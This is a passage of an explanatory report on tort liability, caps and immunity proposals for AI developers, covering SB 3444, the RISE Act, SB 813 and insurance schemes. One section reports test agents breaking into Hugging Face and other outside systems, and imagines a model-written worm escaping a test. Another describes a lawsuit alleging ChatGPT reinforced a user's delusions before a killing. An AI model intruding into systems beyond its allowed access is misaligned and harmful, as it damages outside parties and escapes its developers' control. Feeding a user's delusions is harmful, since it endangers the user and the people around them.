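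The evidence on harm is thinner than that conclusion suggests. In the review's stronger studies of these caps, two results for care other than childbirth show better outcomes, two show worse outcomes and four show no detectable change. Courtemanche and Garuccio themselves warn that a study may detect no effect either because there is none or because its estimates are too imprecise to reveal one.

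Immunity is a more extreme test than a cap. Active-duty members of the American armed forces cannot sue the military doctors who treat them. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, whose work the review covers, found that the doctors ordered fewer diagnostic procedures for these patients and that hospital spending on them was lower. In a 2020 study of births, they found no evidence that immunity made outcomes worse for mothers or babies. Fear of lawsuits is evidently not the main thing that makes a doctor careful. Doctors also have professional standards, work with colleagues who see their mistakes, and meet their patients in person.

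Finding no effect from a malpractice cap also fits Shavell's theory. Malpractice is a negligence system, and in the example above a cap of half the harm did not change what a firm spent under negligence. Malpractice caps also don't limit damages for a patient's medical costs and lost earnings, so carelessness can still be expensive. The finding therefore doesn't show that a cap of only a tenth of the harm would leave care unchanged.

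The standard of care the law sets for doctors may affect how careful they are more than the amount they must pay. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) used hospital records from 1979 to 2005. According to the 2026 review, which cites the published version, higher malpractice standards reduced preventable complications in areas where care had been poor but had no detectable effect where it was already good.

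Patients have a relationship with their doctor and usually some choice, so they are not third parties. Road accidents are closer to the third-party case because drivers injure strangers. Nearly a dozen studies have examined whether tort law makes driving safer, and Jotwell describes the evidence as mixed. Drivers also risk dying in a crash, which gives them a strong reason to be careful regardless of what they would owe.

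### Why rare disasters are hard to study

Nobody has measured how a cap affects the chance of a disaster that does billions of dollars of harm to strangers, and gathering enough accident figures to do so would take a very long time. Suppose 20 firms each have a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster in a year. Together they will cause one every ten years on average, or one every five years if a cap doubles the risk. Over 20 years, doubling the risk raises the average from two disasters to four, but there is still about a one in four chance of seeing two or fewer. The increase could easily go unnoticed, though it would cost the public an average of $1 billion a year if each disaster did $10 billion of harm.

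Full liability may also deter rare disasters less than the example implies. A manager who takes no precautions against a 2% annual risk has about a 90% chance of getting through five years without an accident, and may have left the job before one happens. Akey and Appel found that the increase in pollution came mainly from companies whose executives' pay rewarded volatility. If managers already give little weight to a distant catastrophe, a cap reduces their care by less than the arithmetic suggests.

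For these reasons, it is more useful to measure spending on precautions than to count disasters. The decline in pollution controls after *Bestfoods* was visible within a few years only because American factories have to report their releases of each chemical and what they have done to reduce them. If an industry reports neither its precautions nor its near misses, a legislature that grants it a cap might not be able to tell that firms have become less careful until one of them causes a disaster.

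## What would an AI developer owe third parties with no cap?

In the simplest version of Shavell's analysis, a firm with no cap owes damages for all the harm it causes, up to what it can pay. An AI developer might owe much less, in which case a cap would take less from victims. Congress has not said what developers owe third parties, so their liability depends mostly on the tort law of fifty states, and few courts have applied that law to general-purpose models.

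### An attack on a hospital

Suppose someone uses a general-purpose model to break into a hospital's computers. The computers fail for three days and 12 patients die. The police never find the attacker, so the families and the hospital sue the developer. None of them has a contract with the developer.

Injured third parties would probably sue for negligence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explained that everyone already has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. A company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably endanger. The developer might argue that it merely failed to stop a criminal, as the water company in *Moch* failed to stop a fire. But the developer built the model and gave the attacker access to it, which is closer to what Buick did.

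The families would then have to prove that the developer was careless. They might show that it never tested how well the model could hack, or that its safeguards were easy to get around. Courts treat a breach of a safety statute as strong and sometimes conclusive evidence of negligence, and they also give weight to a failure to follow industry practice. A developer that skips a test its rivals run therefore takes a legal risk even if no regulator requires the test. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey gave developers much the same warning in a 2024 primer for the research organisation RAND.

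Running the test carries a legal risk too, because the families' lawyers would look for an internal report showing that the model could attack hospitals. In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers.

The attacker's crime does not necessarily excuse the developer. Courts now tend to excuse a defendant only if the crime was unforeseeable, and many AI companies have acknowledged that criminals could misuse their models. But some courts have protected gun makers from claims over foreseeable shootings because they thought such claims would be bad for society or hard to manage, and a judge could protect AI developers for the same reasons.

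Even a careless developer owes nothing if the attack would have happened anyway. The families must show that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped this attacker, who might have used a free model or done the work himself if the developer's model had refused. They may not know that he used AI, because the best evidence is in the developer's logs. They must also link each death to the computer failure. After a ransomware attack on a Düsseldorf hospital in 2020, German prosecutors investigated the death of a woman whose ambulance had to go to another city, but they could not show that the delay had killed her.

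If the families prove all this, how much they collect depends on the state's rules on shared fault. Suppose they lost $36 million, and a jury puts 75% of the blame on the attacker and 25% on the developer. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer owes $9 million. In a state where every wrongdoer is liable for the whole loss, it owes $36 million. It can then try to recover $27 million from the attacker, but nobody can find him.

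The same attack would cause other losses, and the limits that courts set long ago would exclude some of them:

| Loss | Amount | Could the victim recover from a careless developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of 12 patients | $36 million | Yes, if the families prove causation |
| Hospital equipment that the attack ruined | $5 million | Yes, as damage to property |
| Hospital records that the attacker deleted | $10 million | Uncertain, because courts disagree about whether data is property |
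| Income lost by a nearby clinic that relied on the hospital's laboratory | $4 million | Usually not, because the loss is purely financial |

If the attacker hit 500 hospitals, the developer might ask a court to limit its liability further. Van der Merwe and his co-authors point out that judges sometimes restrict liability because it would be enormous or indeterminate, as New York's highest court did after the 1977 blackout.

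### Is a model a product?

Under product liability, the families might not have to prove carelessness, but they would have to show that the model is a product and has a defect. In 2024 the most common answer was that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical one. Courts have started to move away from that view. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the judge in *Garcia v. Character.AI* ruled in 2025 that a product liability claim against a chatbot developer could go ahead. The mother of a 14-year-old user who had killed himself brought the claim. The judge treated the app as a product where the claim concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed, but she did not decide whether it was defective.

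The hospital families would have to argue that a model was defective because it did what its user asked. They would probably need to describe a safer design, such as one that refuses more hacking requests, and the case would then look much like a negligence case. Ramakrishnan adds that product liability is a poor fit for some of what developers do, including using a model inside the company before anyone has bought it.

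European law is clearer, because the new directive counts AI software as a product. The families could sue without proving carelessness, and if a defect contributed to the harm, the attacker's part in it would not reduce what the manufacturer owed. The hospital could not sue under the directive, which excludes claims by businesses.

The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for such a law after incidents involving AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own.

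### Is building a model abnormally dangerous?

A company that blasts rock near houses must pay for the damage even if it takes every precaution, because no amount of care removes the danger. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that courts should apply the same rule to advanced AI. Models are getting better at hacking and their safeguards will always be imperfect, so some risk to other people's computers remains however careful the developer is. The rule would also spare juries from working out what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months.

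When courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability, they consider how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, how useful the activity is and how common it is. Strict liability is easier to justify for frontier models because few companies train them and the harm could be very large, but the models' usefulness counts against it. Courts also rarely add activities to the abnormally dangerous category, and they usually do not apply strict liability of this kind to a manufacturer after it has sold a dangerous object. For example, the maker of dynamite is not normally liable for a customer's blasting. A developer that runs its model on its own servers keeps more control than the dynamite maker, but one that publishes the model for anyone to download does not.

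Porcaro also accepts that the rule has traditionally covered physical injury and property damage, so it suits the patients' deaths better than stolen data.

Lawyers also disagree about whether strict liability would be a good idea. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because much of a model's benefit goes to people other than its developer. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to the public, the developer can earn only $1 billion from it, and it will do $2 billion of harm however careful the developer is. Society would gain $8 billion from the model, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion, so it would not release it. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, defends strict liability, arguing that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. The disagreement depends largely on how much of a model's value its developer can charge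 for. If the developer in the example could earn $3 billion, it would release the model under either rule.

### A victim who never used the chatbot

Many of the early lawsuits over chatbots concern harm to a user, but one brought by the estate of Suzanne Adams concerns harm to a third party. In August 2025 her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed Adams, who was 83, at her home in Connecticut and then killed himself. That December her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in California, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was spying on him and that OpenAI had rushed the model's safety testing.

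Soelberg used ChatGPT under OpenAI's terms, which limit what the company owes its users. Adams never agreed to those terms, so the limit does not bind her estate. But the estate must show that OpenAI owed her a duty of care and could have foreseen violence against someone in a user's life. It must also show that ChatGPT's replies, and not only her son's illness, led to the killing. The estate has better evidence than the hospital's families would have, because Soelberg posted videos of many of the conversations online.

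### Models that broke into outside companies

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Porcaro recounts that OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week later, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI later disclosed breaches of several other services. The data known to have been stolen was fairly harmless: answers to a hacking test. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also confirmed that their models entered outside systems during tests.

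Two years earlier, Van der Merwe and his co-authors had imagined a similar case, in which a computer worm written by a model escapes a test and damages millions of machines. They thought the developer could be liable for failing to contain the worm.

Hugging Face had not agreed to be a target, whatever its other dealings with OpenAI. A company in its position avoids some of the hospital's problems, because no criminal's actions come between the developer and the harm, and the developer can identify its own model from its records. But if the victim spends $2 million on investigators and new security, and the intruder has damaged nothing, the loss is purely financial and the economic-loss rule could defeat a negligence claim. Product liability fits poorly too, because the developer was still testing the model and had not sold it.

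Hacking laws may not cover harm done by AI agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators in September that some of these laws require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm thought state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already support civil claims, but also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

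Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could instead adapt negligence law. They would let people claim for financial or emotional harm if a model did something closely resembling serious human wrongdoing, such as breaking into a computer. They would also let a jury hear the case without further proof of carelessness, since such an act suggests that something went wrong in building or testing the model. With both changes, a company in Hugging Face's position would have a much better claim for its $2 million.

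### How much could contracts settle?

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who advised the Trump White House in 2025, argues that contracts can deal with more harm to third parties than safety advocates think, though not with catastrophes. His argument is most plausible where a chain of contracts connects the victim to the developer. Suppose a hospital buys scheduling software that runs on a developer's model, and the model deletes a day's appointments. The hospital has no contract with the developer, but it has one with the software supplier, which has one with the developer. The parties to each contract can bargain in advance over who pays, and the supplier may know better than a judge which mistakes are likely and what they cost.

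The hospital's attacker had no dealings with the hospital, so that chain is broken. A developer and its customer also have no reason to pay for precautions that benefit only people outside their bargain. If a $1 million safeguard would prevent $5 million of expected harm to strangers and none to the customer, the customer will prefer the cheaper model without it.

Even if the chain is unbroken, the developer may not bear the cost. If the software supplier owes the hospital $3 million but the developer's contract limits what it owes the supplier to a year's fees, the supplier bears most of the loss. Ball's argument works for ordinary business losses between companies that can bargain on fairly equal terms, but it is little help to the patients.

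### Bills that would widen liability

Several proposals from members of Congress would make it easier to sue developers, but none was law as of early December 2026. The current Congress ends in January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. A developer would be strictly liable if its system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way. The developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care" and had no contract with the victim. Harm would include financial loss and emotional distress as well as injury and property damage. The bill would also ban contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability.

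The families in the hospital case could sue under this law if the attack was a foreseeable misuse, but the hospital might not be able to. The bill allows suits by the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals. It doesn't list companies, although its headings refer to harm to businesses. Strict liability would also depend on a defect "at the time of sale or distribution", which fits poorly with a model that escapes during a test. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the law would cover any suit begun after it passed, even over earlier harm.

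Hawley responded more directly to the break-ins by introducing a bill with Senator Chris Murphy that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley said developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the bill would add little for bereaved families who can already sue under state law, but it could help companies that have lost only money.

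Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. Legislators circulate discussion drafts for comment before formally introducing a bill. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm.

The SAFE AI Act is also a discussion draft, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. It would mainly set up government testing of frontier models, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That description fits the break-ins well, but it may not fit the hospital attack, which the model's user intended. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months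 to take effect.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published two model bills in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which the bill defines as any of the following:

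- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Twelve deaths at one hospital would not reach the bill's first threshold for strict liability, which is 100 deaths. However, the bill counts all the deaths that one developer's models cause within twelve months, so nine such attacks would reach it, with 108 deaths. The families could also argue that the hospital was critical infrastructure. If that argument failed, they would have to rely on ordinary state law, which the bill leaves in place.

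The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* has no such threshold. It would make every frontier model a product and its developer the manufacturer. It would also have courts consider how well the developer had tested the model, protected it against misuse and kept it under human control. The developer would have to keep its test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If it could not produce them, a court could assume they would have counted against it. This would help the hospital's families, who need the developer's records to show what its model did.

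Both model bills would also void contract terms that make a customer reimburse the developer for these claims. If a victim won $36 million, the developer could not recover the money from a small software company that had built its product on the developer's AI.

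## What limits have been proposed for AI developers, and in exchange for what?

Some legislators want to make AI developers easier to sue, but others have proposed shielding them from lawsuits if they publish safety information or let outsiders check their work. An Illinois bill would have barred claims over the worst disasters, and a bill in Congress would bar claims over AI tools that doctors, lawyers and engineers use. Dean Ball would give immunity to developers that pass a private audit. Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, would borrow from nuclear law by making developers pay damages without proof of fault, up to a very high cap. None of these limits was law as of early December 2026.

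### The Illinois bill

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. The bill covered anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million of computing. Such a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it met certain conditions.

A critical harm was the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to either involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or result from the model doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

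The bill would not have affected claims over the hospital attack in which 12 patients died, because a person directed the attack and the death toll was too low. If an AI agent had attacked nine such hospitals without human direction and 108 patients had died, the developer could have claimed immunity.

To qualify for immunity, a developer had to publish a safety protocol summarising how it tested for critical harms, what results would lead it to act, and how it protected the model from theft. It had to follow the protocol until it released the model, then publish a report summarising the test results and what it had done about any risks. The protocol also had to describe how the developer would watch for harm after release, but immunity did not depend on whether it did so.

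A developer that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly would get no protection. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk one knows about. If a developer released a model unchanged after tests showed it could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, a court might well call that reckless. A developer that never thought to run the test would probably be careless at worst, and the bill set no minimum standard for testing.

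### Easy ways to qualify

Nobody had to audit the protocol or the report. The developer had to explain in the protocol whether it would use outside assessors, but it could answer that it would not. The developer could also make "appropriate redactions" to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information, without explaining them or showing an official the full version.

A developer did not have to publish anything for a new model if it could not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially, in capabilities or in the risk of critical harm, from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. The developer would make that judgement itself before release, and only after a disaster could a court review whether it was reasonable.

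Under the bill, a developer with a similar protocol could instead qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or by signing an agreement that let a federal agency study and evaluate its models. The agency would not have to test the model that caused the harm or conclude that any model was safe.

These substitutes may have gone further than the drafters intended. A developer that used one would have counted as complying with the whole subsection on immunity, including the rule against recklessness. A court would probably have applied the substitute only to the publishing duties, but a reckless developer could have argued that the wording made it immune.

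A developer could also qualify by following another state's "substantially similar" safety rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so the biggest companies might have gained immunity in Illinois for something they already had to do in California.

The bill prohibited false statements only in the certificate that a developer with a federal agreement had to file with the state attorney general, not in the protocol or the report. Victims could have argued that a false summary of test results did not count as a summary, and therefore that the developer had not met the condition.

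### Why a larger disaster would cost less

Suppose a terrorist uses a model to make a chemical weapon, and the developer was careless but not reckless. If the attack does $999 million of property damage and seriously injures fewer than 100 people, ordinary law applies and the developer might owe the full $999 million. If it does $1 billion of damage, the developer would owe nothing. The immunity would cover the whole loss, not just the part above the threshold, so an extra $1 million of damage would eliminate every victim's claim.

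The same would happen with the hundredth serious injury. The developer would have a reason to argue in court that the disaster was larger than it looked, while the victims would want to show that it was smaller. Illinois's highest court had already struck down a damages cap partly because the cap favoured defendants who caused the gravest injuries, so this immunity would probably have faced a similar challenge.

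An ordinary $1 billion cap could have eased insurers' worries about very large losses without this drop in liability to zero. SB 3444 had no such cap, required no insurance and created no fund for victims.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI supported the bill in April. Quartz (2026) reported that a spokesperson praised it for reducing the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework. The bill fitted that aim because it would have stopped applying if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

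Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with state governments, said that a transparency law should make developers accountable and not give them a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators in other states on bills to increase developers' liability, objected that companies would get nearly total protection for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, another law professor, said that a company's liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on its state of mind. By that standard, holding developers liable only for intent or recklessness would be very lenient.

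OpenAI then disowned the central part of the bill, its liability safe harbour, in written testimony that X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026) dates to 12 May. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes Niedermeyer as writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Niedermeyer explained that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety and a path towards national standards. Some people had mistaken the company's silence on the safe harbour for an endorsement.

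That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill. Developers had to publish the protocol and the report only if they wanted immunity, so without the safe harbour the bill would have contained almost nothing to support. The bill's sponsor had also described it as "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer.

The bill's official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline three times. On 22 May the bill went back to the Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go next, and the record lists no action since. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed a rival bill with mandatory audits, SB 315, which became law in July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

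### Immunity for tools that professionals use

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed a different exchange in June 2025. Her *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* would protect a developer when its AI product makes an error while a "learned professional" is using it to serve a client. Learned professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, have a licence, exercise independent judgement and owe their clients a duty of care.

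The professional would remain responsible for the work. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Senator Lummis's office describes a duty to check what the system produces, and denies that the bill creates "blanket immunity for AI". But if an AI tool missed a tumour on a scan and the doctor had good reason to trust it, the patient could not sue the developer, and would lose a claim against the doctor because the doctor was not careless.

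People who were never clients would also lose their claims against the developer. If an engineer relies on an AI tool that overlooks a weakness in a bridge, and the bridge collapses, the drivers' families could sue the engineer for carelessness but not the developer. The bill would protect the developer however large the loss, and an engineer is likely to have much less money than a large AI company.

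In return, the developer would have to publish more than the Illinois bill required. It would need to release a model card (a description of the model's training data, tests, intended uses and limits) and the model specification (the instructions that shape the product's behavior). These instructions include the hidden text the product receives before a user's question, any guiding document used in training, and the instructions given to people who rate its answers. The developer would also have to give professionals a clear account of the product's known failures.

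The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. The bill would not require anyone to check the documents or the justifications. However, it would not block state claims based on fraud or knowing misrepresentation, and it would give no immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct.

Developers would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product fails. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its tool confuses two drugs, and tells no one. If the mistake kills a patient on 20 March, the developer would not lose its immunity because of the delay alone. If the patient dies on 10 April, after the deadline, the family could sue, but only if the missing update caused the death.

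Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that advised Lummis's office on the bill, tentatively endorsed it but worried that 30 days could be too long in a crisis. VentureBeat (2025) also reports concerns that companies might redact too much and that a company could keep its specifications secret by accepting ordinary liability instead. The second problem applies to any voluntary exchange, because the developer with the most to hide may be the one that declines the offer, although its victims would then keep their claims.

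The bill has made no visible progress, as AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors and no action after its introduction. The bill would also do little about catastrophic misuse, such as by terrorists, because it covers only learned professionals' use of AI to serve clients.

### Certification by private bodies

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a government commission that would license private organisations to set safety standards for AI developers. A developer could choose one of these organisations, meet its standards and submit to an annual audit. In exchange, nobody could sue the developer in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

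A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its certifier found that it had broken the rules. The commission could also revoke a certifier's licence for negligence, and every developer with that certifier would then lose its protection. Ball wants this threat to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier. It might also make the commission reluctant to act, since punishing a negligent certifier could expose careful developers to lawsuits.

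Ball mainly argues that AI will become a foundation for most other activity, like electricity or the telephone. Someone who loses money to telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He imagines a world of apes in which one of them finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence. If the seller were liable for everything that drinkers later did with their intelligence, nobody could afford to sell the water.

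The comparison is weak because AI developers can spot criminal customers in ways that an electricity company can't. Ball's own proposal lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards developers could provide, along with making models harder to trick. Negligence law also would not make a careful developer pay for what people do with its model.

He also has practical objections to lawsuits. Judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first safety standards, case by case, and one bad ruling could set back American companies competing with China. Victims would tend to sue the richest company involved, whether or not it was most to blame. Companies that publish their models for anyone to download might face something close to strict liability, because a victim could always argue that keeping the model private would have been safer.

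Ball adds that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the vaccine fund. That is a good argument for a fund, but his proposal does not include one. If a certified developer's customer misused its AI and harmed someone, the victim would have a claim against that customer, who might have no money or be impossible to find.

The immunity would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its model. If a model escaped from a test and broke into other companies' computers, those companies could still sue, as might happen after the break-ins of July 2026. But the families in the hospital attack would have to prove gross negligence or worse.

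Ball also suggests a milder version that would protect developers only below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above it, a developer might get a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care, or no protection at all. Under the second option, the effect on large disasters would be the opposite of the Illinois bill's. If a terrorist used a model to make a chemical weapon, and the developer had been careless but no worse, it would owe:

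| Property damage | Ordinary law | SB 3444 | Ball's threshold version, with no protection above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | $400 million | $0 |
| $999 million | $999 million | $999 million | $999 million |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 | $1 billion |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $0 | $10 billion |

(The table assumes that casualties stay below both proposals' thresholds.) Ball's version also has a sudden jump, at $500 million, and he acknowledges that someone neutral would have to measure the damage before any trial. But the jump would give developers a strong reason to prevent the largest disasters.

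### How California removed the immunity

California considered a bill like Ball's in 2025. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored SB 813 and hoped to become one of the certifiers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) would have given a defendant a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage if a private body had certified the AI system that caused the harm. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. (The bill began as a measure about occupational therapists' records, until Senator Jerry McNerney replaced its contents.)

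This went much further than Ball's proposal, because it protected reckless defendants and was not limited to misuse by others. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee's staff warned that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, and that certifiers competing for customers might lower their standards.

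A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they thought private bodies might keep up with AI better than a government agency could. Consumer lawyers replied that a company could already cite its compliance with a good standard as evidence of reasonable care, so it did not need immunity. Industry groups opposed the bill too. The California Chamber of Commerce called terms such as "heightened care" unclear, and TechNet feared that companies would have too little say in the standards.

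McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. The committee then approved the bill by ten votes to none, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

The law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 includes neither the defence nor the presumption. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. A state agency must set up a system for approving auditors by 2028. Companies do not have to use these auditors, and an auditor's fee cannot depend on its findings. Connecticut's legislature also passed a bill in 2026 for a voluntary pilot programme of independent auditors, according to Transformer.

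California's law gives developers a much smaller reward for an audit, but it is still useful because the evidence may help persuade a jury that a company was careful. It is unknown whether many developers will pay for audits on those terms. Ball considered full immunity the best incentive and expected that some companies might not take part if offered only a presumption.

### A high cap with compulsory insurance

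Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, first proposes increasing frontier developers' liability by making them strictly liable to third parties for a "critical AI occurrence", an event that causes a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The definition could depend on the amount of damage, the type of technical failure or weapon, or whether the event affected critical infrastructure.

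The developer's liability would also be exclusive, so victims could not sue a software company that had built its product on the model. This is stricter than American nuclear law, which lets victims sue a supplier but makes the plant's insurance pay. Exclusive liability would reduce lawsuits and let insurers concentrate their money on one policy.

The developer would then get a cap well above what it could probably pay, and would have to carry insurance. Suppose a disaster does $300 billion of harm and the developer can pay only $50 billion. With a $200 billion cap and insurance for that amount, victims would receive $200 billion instead of $50 billion. Trout would rely on the government to cover risks that private insurers cannot.

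Trout mentions $200 billion as a level above which raising the cap would probably not make developers more careful, though it might make them do less. A precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.2% to 0.1% saves an average of $200 million a year if $200 billion is at stake, and $1 billion a year if $1 trillion is at stake. A $1 trillion cap would therefore make developers more careful than a $200 billion cap only if an important precaution cost between $200 million and $1 billion a year. Trout's claim is plausible, but nobody knows what the next useful precaution will cost.

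Developers have also become much richer since 2024. By May 2026 Anthropic was reportedly about to raise money at a valuation of $900 billion, according to Transformer. A company's valuation could collapse after a catastrophe, so it is a poor measure of what victims could collect. But $200 billion might no longer be well above what the richest developers could pay, so the cap could reduce what their victims receive.

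Finding the insurance would be harder than choosing the amount. A $200 billion policy would be 400 times the private cover that an American nuclear plant must buy. Even if a $200 billion loss had only a one in 1,000 chance each year, the average cost would be $200 million a year before the insurer charged for expenses or uncertainty. The government might have to back most of the cover.

Trout expects insurers not only to pay claims but also to study how a disaster could occur and inspect developers closely, because there would be so few past accidents to learn from. Insurers would probably have to pool their money, which would remove the usual fear that an insurer's safety research will benefit its competitors. The nuclear industry offers some support for this view. Its private safety body once took warnings that managers had ignored to a utility's board and the federal regulator, and the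 chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

But nuclear engineers understand their reactors far better than researchers understand AI models. An insurer can check whether a pump works, but may struggle to tell whether a model will behave differently after deployment than it did in testing. If so, compulsory insurance would do more to compensate victims than to encourage precautions.

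### How the proposals compare

| | SB 3444 | RISE Act | Ball | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected party | Frontier developers | Developers of AI products that professionals use | Certified frontier developers | Frontier developers above the cap, and other companies completely |
| Claims affected | Anyone's, over a critical harm | Anyone's, over an error in professional work | Anyone's, over misuse by others | Third parties' claims over a critical AI occurrence |
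| Most the developer can owe | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, or nothing below a threshold | A cap above what it could probably pay |
| Condition | Publish a protocol and report, or use a substitute | Publish and update detailed documents | Meet private standards and pass yearly audits | Carry insurance |
| How protection ends | Intent, recklessness or a failed condition | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, a failed condition or a late update that causes harm | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence or loss of certification | No stated exception |

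The proposals also protect developers against quite different accidents. If a developer had met every condition and was careless but no worse, it would owe the following:

| Accident | SB 3444 | RISE Act | Ball's full immunity | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user makes a nerve agent with a model's help and kills 200 people | Nothing | Ordinary damages | Nothing | All losses up to the cap |
| A model escapes from a test and does $2 billion of property damage | Unclear | Ordinary damages | Ordinary damages | All losses up to the cap |
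| An engineer's AI tool misses a weakness in a bridge, which collapses and kills 20 drivers | Ordinary damages | Nothing | Ordinary damages | Ordinary damages, unless the collapse counts as a critical AI occurrence |

Trout's proposal is the only one that could leave victims of the first two accidents better off than under ordinary law, because they would not have to prove carelessness and an insurer would help to pay. Under the other three, victims would give up a claim that a rich developer might have paid in full.

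The Illinois bill leaves unclear whether a developer would have immunity if its model escaped during testing, because the conditions for immunity are tied to the model's release. The developer had to follow its protocol before release and publish its report on the day of release. After an escape, the company could argue that its report was not yet due, while victims could reply that a developer with no report had not earned immunity.

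## Would a cap tied to safety disclosure suit catastrophic AI harm?

Three of the four proposals for AI developers offer protection in exchange for publishing safety information or passing an audit. That exchange makes sense only if the public learns something new and victims of a disaster still receive money.

### What would disclosure buy?

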